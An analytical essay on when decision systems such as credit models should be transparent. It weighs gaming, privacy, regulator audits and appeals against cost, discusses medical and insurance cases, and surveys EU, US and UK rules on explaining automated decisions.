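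Partial explanations can lead people to misunderstand the model and act against their own interests. For example, an applicant whose letter mentions only her debts might pay them off with her savings, then find that the model also counts savings. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* proves that, under its assumptions, a firm can avoid this by recommending actions. Such recommendations, which include counterfactual explanations, are enough to bring about any response that doesn't harm the person. So the bank may be able to give useful advice while keeping most of its model secret.

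### Gaming

People can game a system when it measures something other than what its owner wants to know. The bank wants borrowers who will repay, but it has to judge them by signs such as their recent balances. If applicants learn that a low balance on the day of the application helps, some will move their debts elsewhere for the day. In general, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, which economists call Goodhart's law.

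A field experiment in Kenya measured how much damage this can do. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) first reported the experiment, which had 1,557 participants. The later figures come from the same researchers' *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). The researchers built a smartphone app like those some lenders use to judge borrowers by their phone habits. Participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings a week if the app guessed from their calls, texts and apps that they were, for instance, high earners.

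Some participants knew only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula in ordinary language, as the study's online appendix (2026) describes. One version started at 200 shillings, subtracted 1 shilling for every ten texts sent, and added 5 for every ten calls made. Sliders let people see how much they would earn if they behaved differently.

Disclosing the formula reduced the performance of ordinary decision rules by 23%. The researchers model a person's response as:

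observed behaviour = natural behaviour + C⁻¹β

β is the set of weights that the formula gives to different behaviours, and C is the cost of changing them. People therefore change most what is both well rewarded and cheap to change. Outgoing texts and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and average call length was easier to manipulate than the variation in call length.

The researchers estimated these costs by paying people to change one behaviour at a time. They then trained new rules that accounted for the expected gaming, and disclosing these rules reduced performance by only 9.3%. Both figures are uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, but they suggest that good design can prevent much of the performance loss from disclosure.

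The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary refusal letter, which doesn't include a complete formula or a calculator. But the average weekly payment was about the size of a typical Kenyan digital loan, around $5, and people might try much harder to get a mortgage.

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, define a general measure of this cost:

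price of transparency = designer's cost with a transparent algorithm / designer's cost with an opaque one

A price of 1.2 would mean that transparency raises the designer's costs by a fifth. But the ratio doesn't include what the people being assessed gain from knowing the rules, so a high price doesn't prove that secrecy is better for society. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019) objects that policy debates often assume it is.

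Disclosure may even be profitable. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models an employer that pays a fixed wage and wants to hire only talented people. The employer can observe two features of each applicant. One makes people more productive, as a good training course might, and talented people can acquire it more easily. The other is only correlated with talent, and anyone who knows about it can fake it with almost no effort.

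While the algorithm is secret, the second feature helps set talented applicants apart, so they invest less in the first. Once the employer publishes the algorithm, everyone fakes the second feature, and talented applicants have to invest more in the first. If investing is much easier for them than for others, the employer can now tell who is talented. If it is only slightly easier, everyone invests and the employer can't tell who is talented, but it may still gain because the people it hires are more productive.

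When the employer gains, the applicants often lose, because they pay for the extra investment. In most cases where the employer prefers transparency, the applicants prefer secrecy, and vice versa. The argument that transparency can be profitable is theoretical and includes no data on firms that have profited. It would apply to the bank if disclosure led people to pay their bills on time, but not if it only led them to move their debts around.

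### Private data

An explanation of a loan decision can reveal information about people other than the applicant. Some newer models for tabular data can show which earlier borrowers counted most towards a decision. Even if the bank removes their names, an applicant in a small town might recognise a neighbour who went bankrupt last year. A letter that discusses only the applicant's own debts is much less likely to expose someone else.

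Keeping the records needed for explanations can also conflict with privacy. As Beaudouin and colleagues explain, automatic passport gates at European airports should generally not store personal data, including the reason why a traveller's face failed to match the passport photograph. Without these records, nobody can tell a rejected traveller what went wrong, and it is difficult to check whether the gates fail more often for people with certain skin colours.

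Developers encounter similar problems. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Some described having to weigh privacy against accuracy, accountability or transparency. One pointed out that finding out who was responsible for a failure might require information that the parties want to keep private. The interviews don't measure how much private data explanations reveal.

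### Is it enough to be transparent to a regulator?

One way to reduce all these risks is to inform a regulator and tell applicants less. In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), the data scientist Eli Talbert calls disclosure to regulators "audit transparency" and disclosure to the people assessed "operational transparency". Talbert recommends audit transparency when three conditions all hold: people have strong incentives to game the system, they can work out how their details affect the result, and the system measures something other than its real goal. Credit scoring meets all three. Approved researchers could also study a system in a secure setting, as they already do with confidential US Census Bureau data.

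*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses how a regulator could supervise a lender's model that is too complex to understand in full. In the paper's main setup, the regulator knows the population of borrowers but sees only a summary of the model, a simple linear formula fitted to its predictions using a few variables. The regulator can either specify what that summary must look like or allow only models simple enough to understand completely.

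Suppose the lender's ideal predictions are f and the regulator's are fᴿ, and both want to minimise the squared difference from their ideal. The regulator does better by allowing the complex model if:

error in summarising (f − fᴿ) < error in summarising fᴿ

The regulator needs a good summary of where it disagrees with the lender, and can ignore the rest of the model. If it is worried about racial disparities, it should examine the variables most closely related to race, even if other variables explain more of the model's behaviour.

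Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 American credit records, using a boosted-tree model with more than 500 features. The table shows how much more often the lender would approve applicants who did not belong to an ethnic or racial minority than applicants who did.

| Form of regulation | Approval gap |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 points |
| Simple, fully transparent model | 3.5 points |
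| Complex model with a general summary | 0.9 points |
| Complex model with a summary aimed at group differences | close to 0 |

The simple model was also considerably worse at predicting repayment, but it was a linear regression on a few variables. An EBM might have come much closer to the boosted trees.

These results make a good case for audits, but a refused applicant learns nothing from a summary that only the regulator sees. Talbert accepts that less disclosure makes it harder for people to challenge decisions. People should still learn that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used, and they should have a real way to seek a remedy. Audits also protect people only if the regulator has the skill to understand what it receives.

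### A worked example

Suppose the bank is choosing between an opaque model and a slightly less accurate transparent one. It handles 10,000 applications a year, and each wrong decision costs £500, counting the losses of everyone affected. Applicants who can see the reasons for a refusal can appeal against it.

| | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 800 | 850 |
| Errors corrected on appeal | 0 | 120 |
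| Errors that remain | 800 | 730 |
| Cost of remaining errors | £400,000 | £365,000 |

The transparent procedure saves £35,000 before its own running costs, which include the staff who write explanations and hear appeals. If these costs are £20,000, the procedure is £15,000 cheaper overall and the bank needs no moral argument to choose it. If they are £50,000, it is £15,000 more expensive, or £1.50 per application. Only a non-economic reason could justify that expense, for instance that the bank owes people an explanation for decisions that affect their lives.

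If the £500 covers only the bank's losses, the bank would have to add its customers' losses before deciding that transparency was uneconomic. The transparent procedure leaves 70 fewer errors, so if each error also cost customers about £215 on average, the procedure would break even for society as a whole, although the bank would still lose money.

The £15,000 gain in the cheaper case is also fragile, because it represents only 30 errors. It would disappear if gaming caused 30 more mistakes, if appeals corrected 90 errors instead of 120, or if the opaque procedure allowed appeals that corrected 30 errors. The last of these is quite possible if some errors come from mistakes in applicants' records.

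### A constraint, a weight or a tie-breaker?

When the running costs are £50,000, the bank's choice depends on whether it treats transparency as a constraint. If it does, it must give applicants reasons, however much it could save by not doing so. Applicants then keep their explanations even when an opaque model becomes more profitable.

The objection is that a constraint sets no upper limit on cost. The bank would have to pay even if the running costs were £5 million and the money might do far more good elsewhere. Constraints can also conflict, as transparency and privacy do at the passport gate, where nobody can fully honour both. In reply, a defender can narrow the constraint, so that the bank must always give the main reasons for a refusal but may weigh the cost of explaining more. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation has a similar limit, since it applies only if the burden is tolerable.

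If the bank treats transparency as one weighted goal among several, it gives transparency a value w and chooses the transparent procedure when:

money saved + w > 0

Suppose transparency costs the bank £15,000. The bank stays transparent if the value placed on transparency, w, is £16,000, and becomes opaque if w is £14,000. Beaudouin and colleagues' net-benefit rule and Hayes's overridable duty of transparency both work this way.

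One objection is that someone has to choose w, and a bank that chooses it after seeing the accounts can get whatever answer it wants. Another is that small savings for many people can outweigh a serious wrong to a few. If w is £14,000, saving £1.50 on each of 10,000 applications is enough to justify an opaque model, even though it leaves 120 people with wrong refusals they could otherwise have overturned.

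Constraints and weights are closely related. Blattner and colleagues note that a penalty for unequal treatment in the regulator's calculation can be understood as another way of writing a limit on inequality. Similarly, a bank could often find a weight that leads it to provide as much explanation as a fixed minimum would. But the results can differ when circumstances change, such as when explanations become twice as expensive. A bank with a fixed minimum then pays more for the same amount, while a bank with a fixed weight may provide less.

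A bank that treats transparency as a tie-breaker rejects the transparent procedure if it costs even £1 more than the alternative. This is easy to defend to shareholders, but two procedures almost never cost exactly the same, so the principle would hardly ever change a decision.

Uncertainty makes the tie-breaker more useful than this suggests. Suppose the running costs are £35,000 and the bank expects appeals to correct between 90 and 150 errors. The transparent procedure could then lose or save the bank up to £15,000, which the bank might reasonably call a tie. But if it accepts a possible loss of £15,000 for the sake of transparency, it is already giving transparency some weight.

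## When should transparency be a design purpose, and when may a system stay opaque?

The bank doesn't need to weigh transparency against cost for every program it runs. Its spam filter may be as opaque as its credit model, but few people would want the filter's decisions explained. Philosophers have proposed several factors for telling such cases apart: how serious and reversible the harm from a mistake would be, whether anyone can check the output independently, whether someone is entitled to contest the decision, and how much power the organisation has over the people concerned.

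Walmsley (2020) points out in *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* that some kinds of transparency are easy to provide even for an opaque system. An organisation can tell people why it built the system, what the system can and cannot do, and whether they are dealing with a machine. This requires little more than honesty, so organisations rarely have a good excuse for not doing it. It is harder to decide when people also need to know why a system produced a particular output.

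### Which decisions need an explanation?

Many AI guidelines require AI itself to be explainable. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that this puts the requirement in the wrong place. If a child hits her brother, her parents can reasonably demand a reason. If she suddenly starts dancing, "I don't know" is a good enough answer. It would be odd to require that the child be explainable in general. The argument can be set out as follows:

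1. People owe others an explanation for decisions that could harm them, but not for harmless ones.
2. Whether a decision could cause harm depends on its context and consequences, not on who or what makes it.
3. So the requirement belongs to particular decisions, not to AI systems as such.
4. Many useful AI systems make only low-risk decisions.
5. So a general requirement would sacrifice their benefits for no good reason.

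One of Robbins's examples is software that flags a card payment as possible fraud. The bank locks the card until the customer confirms that she made the payment. A false alarm is annoying, but she can resolve it herself. Another example is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that this software cannot cause harm, because a caller whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. But Robbins notes a colleague's worry that operators may come to rule out a cardiac arrest whenever the software gives no alert. Some callers would then be worse off, so we can't tell whether an output is harmless without knowing how people respond to it.

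Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make decisions that do need an explanation, and that if organisations automate these decisions at all, they should use rules written by people. This conclusion relies on the claim, which Buijsman disputes, that anyone who can judge a system's reasons could also write the rules. Robbins also overlooks interpretable models that learn from data. For example, a bank can train a table of points on its records and still use the table to explain each refusal.

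Attaching the requirement to decisions also creates a practical problem, because people can use one output for several decisions. A bank might use the same risk score to choose who receives an advertisement, to set credit limits and to refuse mortgages. The supplier of the score can't know in advance which of these decisions its customers will use it for. The bank would therefore have to review each new use of the score.

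Robbins thinks the explanation should go to the person using the system, such as a loan officer, because an applicant can't judge whether her debt-to-income ratio justified a refusal. The loan officer is better placed to judge that. But the applicant may be the only person who knows that the bank recorded her income wrongly, and she can ask an adviser about anything she can't judge herself.

### Can anyone check the output?

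Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, distinguishes outputs that people can verify from outputs they cannot. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is. Robbins argues that an explanation of the classification then has no ethical value, although it might teach researchers something about skin cancer. By contrast, nobody can verify that a system picked the best candidate for a job, because even if that candidate does well, someone the system rejected might have done better.

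People need reasons in this second kind of case, but Robbins doubts that post-hoc explanations can supply them. Using one is like asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. The comparison is fair for many feature attributions, but less so for counterfactual explanations, which the bank can check against the system itself.

A more serious difficulty is that people can often check for only one kind of mistake. For example, doctors don't usually biopsy a mole that the system has classified as harmless. The table shows how people discover mistakes in four cases.

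| System | When it wrongly flags or refuses | When it wrongly clears or approves |
|---|---|---|
| Mole classifier | A biopsy finds no cancer | Nobody may notice until the cancer has grown |
| Card-fraud flag | The customer confirms the payment | The customer sees the theft on her statement |
| Loan decision | Nobody learns that the applicant would have repaid | The borrower defaults |
| Spam filter | The user finds the message in the spam folder, if she looks | The user sees the spam |

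The bank therefore learns much more from its records about bad loans than about unfair refusals. It could learn more about unfair refusals by lending to a few applicants it would normally refuse, but that costs money and doesn't help the applicants it still refuses.

Checks can also come too late or do harm themselves. Robbins thinks that facial recognition needs no explanation if someone can compare the faces or look at an identity card. But if police stop a woman because of a false match, her identity card clears her only after the stop, and she can still reasonably ask why it happened. Being able to check an output is a good reason to tolerate opacity only if the check is easy and comes before any serious harm.

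### Does the person have a right to object, or a way to avoid the decision?

There is reason to require an explanation even when a decision is correct, because the person affected may still be entitled to contest it, just as a guilty defendant is entitled to a hearing. The arguments from self-advocacy and legitimacy support this entitlement most strongly when an organisation holds power that people can't avoid. Someone who depends on a welfare office can't take her claim elsewhere, whereas a listener who dislikes a music service's recommendations can ignore them or use another service.

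Some private companies have power similar to that of public bodies, so designers in either sector should ask what a person who is refused could do next. The answer may change as more organisations adopt a system, even if its code stays the same.

### Keeping the opaque system away from the final decision

These conditions seem to exclude opaque systems from most serious decisions, because current methods often fail to explain them well. Buijsman proposes a way to keep using them:

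1. People should be able to explain high-stakes decisions, both to improve the outcomes and to respect those affected.
2. A person can explain a decision without explaining every tool that helped, if the decision rests on grounds the person has examined.
3. This is difficult when the system's output is in substance the decision, because the person can then do little except accept or reject it.
4. So organisations should avoid opaque systems whose output matches the final decision or is closely related to it, but may use them in other roles.

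Under this proposal, the bank should not ask an employee to sign an opaque recommendation to refuse a loan. Buijsman presents this as a strong reason to look for another arrangement, not as an absolute ban. Robbins and Buijsman both hold that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, but Buijsman would still let machine learning support a decision that needs one. Three cases are meant to show how.

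### Suggesting tests for suspected sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill a patient within hours. The standard blood culture takes at least eight hours, so doctors often have to act before the result arrives. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) interviewed six American clinicians who had used a widely adopted system that raises an alarm when a patient's risk score passes a threshold. All six ignored it. One emergency doctor said its alarms came three or four hours after the staff had recognised the illness. The system listed the factors behind each score, but so deep in the interface that only one of the six knew about them.

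The researchers built a prototype, SepsisLab, to help with the earlier steps of forming hypotheses and gathering evidence. It ranks the five missing laboratory tests that would most reduce the uncertainty of its prediction. A doctor can select a test, such as lactate, and see how its result might change the patient's predicted risk. She then orders the test and interprets the real result herself. Buijsman argues that she can explain her diagnosis using the tests, without mentioning the system.

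SepsisLab fits the proposal less neatly than Buijsman suggests. It shows a risk score for the present and the next four hours, although Buijsman writes that it does not directly predict the risk of sepsis. It also colours the list of patients green, yellow or red. A doctor who sees a patient marked red may find it hard to set that aside when she makes the diagnosis. A version that showed only the suggested tests would fit better, but it would lack the early warning that several of the clinicians had asked for.

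The suggestions can cause problems even without a score. They identify tests that would make the model more certain, which are not always the tests that would reveal its mistakes. If the model is confidently wrong about a patient, it may put the one test that would show the error low on the list. The doctor could then give a full and honest explanation based on incomplete evidence. Buijsman assumes that clinicians will still be able to decide which tests they need, but they might lose that skill if they usually follow the list.

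There is also little evidence that SepsisLab improves diagnoses. The six clinicians who assessed the prototype liked it, but this doesn't show they would diagnose real patients earlier or more accurately with it.

### An independent reader in breast screening

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Buijsman's second case is a Swedish trial by Dembrower and colleagues, which compared this practice with a reading by one radiologist and one AI system. The radiologist and the system read each mammogram independently, so the system could not influence the radiologist's first judgement. As Buijsman describes it, the woman went for further tests if either reading flagged a possible cancer. Pairing a radiologist with the system found more cancers and took much less of the radiologists' time.

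But flagged examinations went to a consensus discussion before any further tests, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. Of 54,991 women, 5,489 had an examination flagged and 1,348 were recalled. The discussion led to a recall for 14.2% of examinations flagged by one radiologist alone, but for only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. The radiologists may have been right to reject most of the AI's flags as false alarms. Still, they had to decide whether to trust an opaque output, the problem that the independent reading was supposed to avoid.

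British research suggests that people who check an AI's findings sometimes decide wrongly. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), 22 National Health Service readers settled 8,732 disputed cases from a sample of 50,000 women. With AI as the second reader, the final results were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5%. The readers corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it in some cases where the woman was later diagnosed with cancer. The researchers think better explanations could help find such cancers earlier, although they did not test this.

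Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a similar arrangement with records from five NHS screening services. One human and one AI reader found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two human readers had found. This arrangement cut reading time by 32%, but the number of readings needed to settle disagreements rose by 60%. The NHS software also requires a reason for each recall, and the AI did not provide one.

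Marking suspicious regions on the image may be a good compromise. In the live screening described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), the AI checked mammograms after the human readers had decided not to recall the woman. If it flagged a mammogram, senior readers looked at it again with the AI's regions marked. Clinicians told the women who were then recalled that an AI tool had detected something. A marked region shows readers where to look, but not why the AI flagged the tissue. It helps less if the signs of cancer are too subtle for the readers to see, and the AI could add most in these cases.

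The arrangement also needs transparency about performance. When Kelly and colleagues ran their system at 12 London sites without letting it affect patients, it initially flagged 11% to 12% of women, while the first human reader flagged 4% to 5%. The researchers had set the system's threshold using older records and had to adjust it. They needed current figures to discover the problem, but they didn't need explanations of individual readings.

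### Automatic approval of insurance claims

In the third case, from Zerilli and colleagues, a health insurance company uses an AI system to score each claim. The company automatically pays claims that score highly enough and regularly checks some of them. An employee assesses the others without help from the AI. The company presents these as complicated claims that need human attention, and the employee approves a sizeable share of them. As Buijsman points out, anyone whose claim is refused can ask the employee for the reasons, and nobody needs to contest an approval.

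The arrangement works only if the employee judges each claim afresh. She knows that the system didn't approve the claims on her desk, so she may start to treat them as suspicious. The company could reduce this risk by mixing in some high-scoring claims without telling her which ones they are.

The opaque step may also be unfair to a group even if staff treat everyone alike. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 claims, and staff refuse 30% of the claims they read from each group.

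| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Paid automatically | 900 | 600 |
| Read by staff | 100 | 400 |
| Refused | 30 | 120 |

Staff could give a good reason for each of the 150 refusals. But people in group B are four times as likely to be refused, and nobody could tell from those reasons that the company pays similar claims from group A without reading them. People in group B also wait longer for their money. To find the problem, the company would have to compare how often the system sends each group's claims to staff.

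The case is also hard to copy where approval can have bad consequences. A bank may harm a borrower by approving a loan she can't repay. If an employer has one vacancy, automatically accepting one applicant means rejecting everyone else, so somebody would still need to explain the choice.

### Can people contest a decision without an explanation?

Walmsley suggests that people could have a way to challenge an opaque system instead of an explanation of it. They need not know how it reached a decision to argue that the decision is wrong or unfair. Walmsley describes three ways to make this possible:

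- A person reviews the output and can overrule it. The review may be slow, and the reviewer may have biases too.
- Developers ask users during design and testing whether the system's decisions seem accurate and fair, and set standards accordingly.
- The system learns from successful challenges, as a music service learns when a listener dislikes a song.

Learning from challenges is harder in adversarial settings. Nearly every defendant would object to a high risk score, so a court could not treat each objection as evidence of a mistake. Walmsley suggests using other signals, such as how often parole boards override the score or whether borrowers repay despite a poor prediction. But a bank can observe repayment only among people it has lent to.

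Buijsman's objection, that people can't rebut reasoning they don't know, applies to some challenges but not others. A group can compare results to show that a system treats it worse. Reporters did this with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The company kept its calculations secret, but the reporters found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. Such statistics can't show that a particular defendant's score was wrong, however. Henin and Le Métayer's procedure for proposing a different rule is also hard to use when nobody knows the existing one.

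A fresh review avoids much of this difficulty. If a loan officer decides the case again without seeing the system's score, she can give her own reasons, and the applicant can respond to them. The applicant still has to prepare her case without knowing what counted against her, so she may leave out something relevant, such as two months she spent in hospital. The review also helps only those who ask for it. People who assume the computer was right, or who don't have time to ask, are left with the original decision. Contestability is therefore a reasonable substitute for an explanation only if the review is easy to obtain, starts from scratch, and ends with reasons.

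### When transparency conflicts with another principle

Sometimes an explanation is justified but would harm someone else or help people cheat. The bank can often avoid the conflict by changing what it discloses or to whom.

Whether security justifies secrecy depends partly on what the secrecy protects. Walmsley mentions that if a program that screens job applications favours certain universities, applicants can add "Oxford" or "Cambridge" in invisible white text. A measure that is harder to fake would serve the employer better than keeping the rule secret. Secrecy is easier to defend for fraud detection, because criminals will adapt to almost any rule they discover.

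When keeping records would conflict with privacy, a check by a person can sometimes replace them. A traveller rejected by an automatic passport gate can go to an officer, who compares her face with the photograph, so she doesn't need the gate to store her data. These checks don't show whether the gates reject some groups more often, but the authorities could test this with volunteers who agree to have their data kept.

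Fairness is a harder case because a simpler model may be easier to explain but treat a minority worse. In the lending study by Blattner and colleagues, the fully transparent model left a larger gap in approvals than a complex model under a well-designed audit. A bank facing that choice would have good reason to prefer the complex model. An exact explanation of the simpler model would not give wrongly refused applicants their loans. With the complex model, the bank could still offer refused applicants a fresh review with reasons. But it should first check whether a better interpretable model would remove the conflict.

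Walmsley argues that we also need transparency to choose between fairness and accuracy, because we must know how much a characteristic such as race contributes to a decision. Error rates for each group would often be enough for this choice. But the organisation can calculate them only if it knows each person's group, which is sensitive information.

### Five questions for a designer

The conditions can combine into a short test. The right to contest a decision comes before the possibility of checking it, because the right still holds when the decision is correct.

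1. Could a wrong output cause serious harm, including through many small harms to the same people? If not, the system may stay opaque.
2. Is someone entitled to contest the decision, or unable to avoid the organisation's power? If so, somebody must be able to explain the decision, so go to question 4.
3. Will both kinds of mistake come to light in time to put them right? If so, the system may stay opaque as long as someone monitors its errors.
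4. Can a person make the final decision on grounds they can state, without relying on the system's verdict? If so, an opaque system may support them. If not, use an interpretable model or leave the decision to people.
5. Would the explanation endanger privacy, security or fairness? If so, first try to limit what it contains or who receives it.

A loan refusal can cause serious harm, so the applicant should be able to contest it, whether or not the law requires this. The bank could use an interpretable model, or let an opaque system approve the safest applications and have staff decide the rest without seeing the system's score. If it uses the opaque system, it should check which groups the system sends to staff and whether the people the system approves can afford their loans. The refusal letter can give the main reasons without revealing the whole model.

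A fraud flag that briefly locks a card usually passes at question 3. The customer can clear a false alarm in a minute, and she will probably notice a theft the system missed. The answer changes if she is abroad and can't reach the bank, or if the system keeps blocking the same group of customers. It also changes if the bank uses the flag to close her account. She could then lose access to her wages, so the bank should have someone investigate and give her reasons, even if it withholds details that would help criminals.

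A missed case of sepsis can be fatal, and patients are entitled to know why a doctor did or did not treat them. An opaque system may suggest tests if the doctor can justify her diagnosis from the results. The hospital should also follow up patients for whom the system suggested nothing useful, because the doctor's explanation can't reveal a test that nobody thought to order.

A spam filter normally passes at question 1, since the user can look in the spam folder and recover a message. A filter that deleted messages without telling her would be riskier, because one of them might be a job offer or a court notice. Filters can also harm senders. If a large email provider blocks a small company's messages to millions of people, the company may lose its customers without knowing why. The company should be able to get a review and a reason, although the provider may have to keep the reason general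 to avoid helping spammers.

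## What does the law require, and for what purpose?

A bank that sees no moral reason to explain a refused loan may still have a legal duty to do so. What it has to say, and to whom, depends on the purpose of the law in question. In CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas reviewed European Union (EU) legislation, rulings of the EU's Court of Justice and the French administrative code. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a research body whose members include regulators, companies and universities. Maxwell and Dumas found that legal duties to explain algorithms serve five purposes:

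- contestability, so that people can challenge decisions
- empowerment, so that people can adapt to a system and know less of a disadvantage against its owner
- control over how well the system performs
- evaluation of individual results by the staff who act on them
- openness in public administration.

The list leaves out explanations that help engineers improve their models, because Maxwell and Dumas expect market forces to produce those without a law.

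### Which EU rules are in force?

The two EU laws that matter most to the bank are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them. A bank that builds its own credit model is both a provider and a deployer. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as a high-risk use, and most of the Act's detailed duties concern high-risk uses.

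The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

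The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that sells one copy of a credit model to a bank in November 2027 can keep selling the same model to other banks without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were already on the market.

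### Contesting a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to face a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A bank may still automate a loan decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. When the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

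Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, which made it unclear whether the lender or the agency had made the decision about a loan. In a German case, a lender refused someone a loan after the agency SCHUFA supplied an unfavourable score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 (case C-634/21) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that otherwise the applicant might not get an explanation from either company, because the agency could reply that it had decided nothing and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

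The ruling concerned a separate agency, but its reasoning also makes it risky for the bank to rely on an employee's signature. If the employee nearly always follows the score, a court could conclude that the score determined the outcome. The bank would be safer if she assessed the application without seeing the score.

In February 2025 the Court explained what "meaningful information" includes (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually used to get this result from the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But it might be enough to say how far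 different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The Court also limited the use of trade secrecy as a defence. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law can't impose a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The bank may therefore be able to withhold part of its model from the applicant, but it can't decide alone which part.

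The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, in a separate package on data law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft by EU member states then dropped the change. In mid-July the package was still going through the Council and Parliament, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). The AI amendment that took effect that month does not change the GDPR, so the existing Articles 15 and 22 still bind the bank.

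Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, if they significantly affect someone in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22, this right also applies when a person makes the final decision. CERRE had criticised the Commission's 2021 draft for having no explicit rules on explaining individual decisions, and Article 86 fills that gap.

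The loan applicant probably can't use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus neither amended nor postponed it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. Even then, the exemption for older systems may defeat her claim. Read literally, the exemption frees a deployer from all the high-risk rules, including Article 86, as long as the system's design stays the same, though a court might read it more narrowly.

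In American law, a refusal of credit triggers the duty to give reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. But the official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. This might help her find a wrong date in her file, but it wouldn't show her whether the lender was justified in considering how long she had lived at her address.

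The commentary also accepts more than one way to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. The lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different answers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 24 |
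| Payment history | 30 | 36 | 40 |

She falls furthest short on income when compared with people who just passed, and on payment history when compared with all applicants, by 10 points in each case. A lender could lawfully put either reason first.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in 2022 that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that lenders can't tick a reason on a sample form unless it is the real one. Guidance is easier to revoke than legislation, and the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025. But the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the guidance.

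State laws are beginning to cover other automated decisions. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules will require many businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions to explain to people, on request, its logic and how it affected the outcome. The rules cover decisions about jobs, housing and lending, but exempt data subject to federal financial privacy law, which may exclude much of the data banks hold. Colorado's legislature passed a law in 2024 requiring reasons for decisions and letting people correct their data and appeal to a human, but postponed it in 2025.

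The United Kingdom inherited Article 22's general restriction on automating significant decisions from the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally lets organisations automate them if they inform people, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British bank therefore has more freedom to automate loan decisions, and its customers rely more on being able to contest them afterwards.

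### Helping people adapt

A hotel that lists its rooms on a booking website wants to know what would move it up the rankings, even if it never wants to contest a decision. The EU's platform-to-business regulation requires platforms to tell businesses the main parameters of a ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. CERRE notes that, under the official guidelines, platforms should give more than a bare list, but not so much detail that businesses can't use it. Platforms need not disclose anything that would help businesses manipulate the ranking. Consumers receive similar information, but the purpose is to keep the ranking from misleading them.

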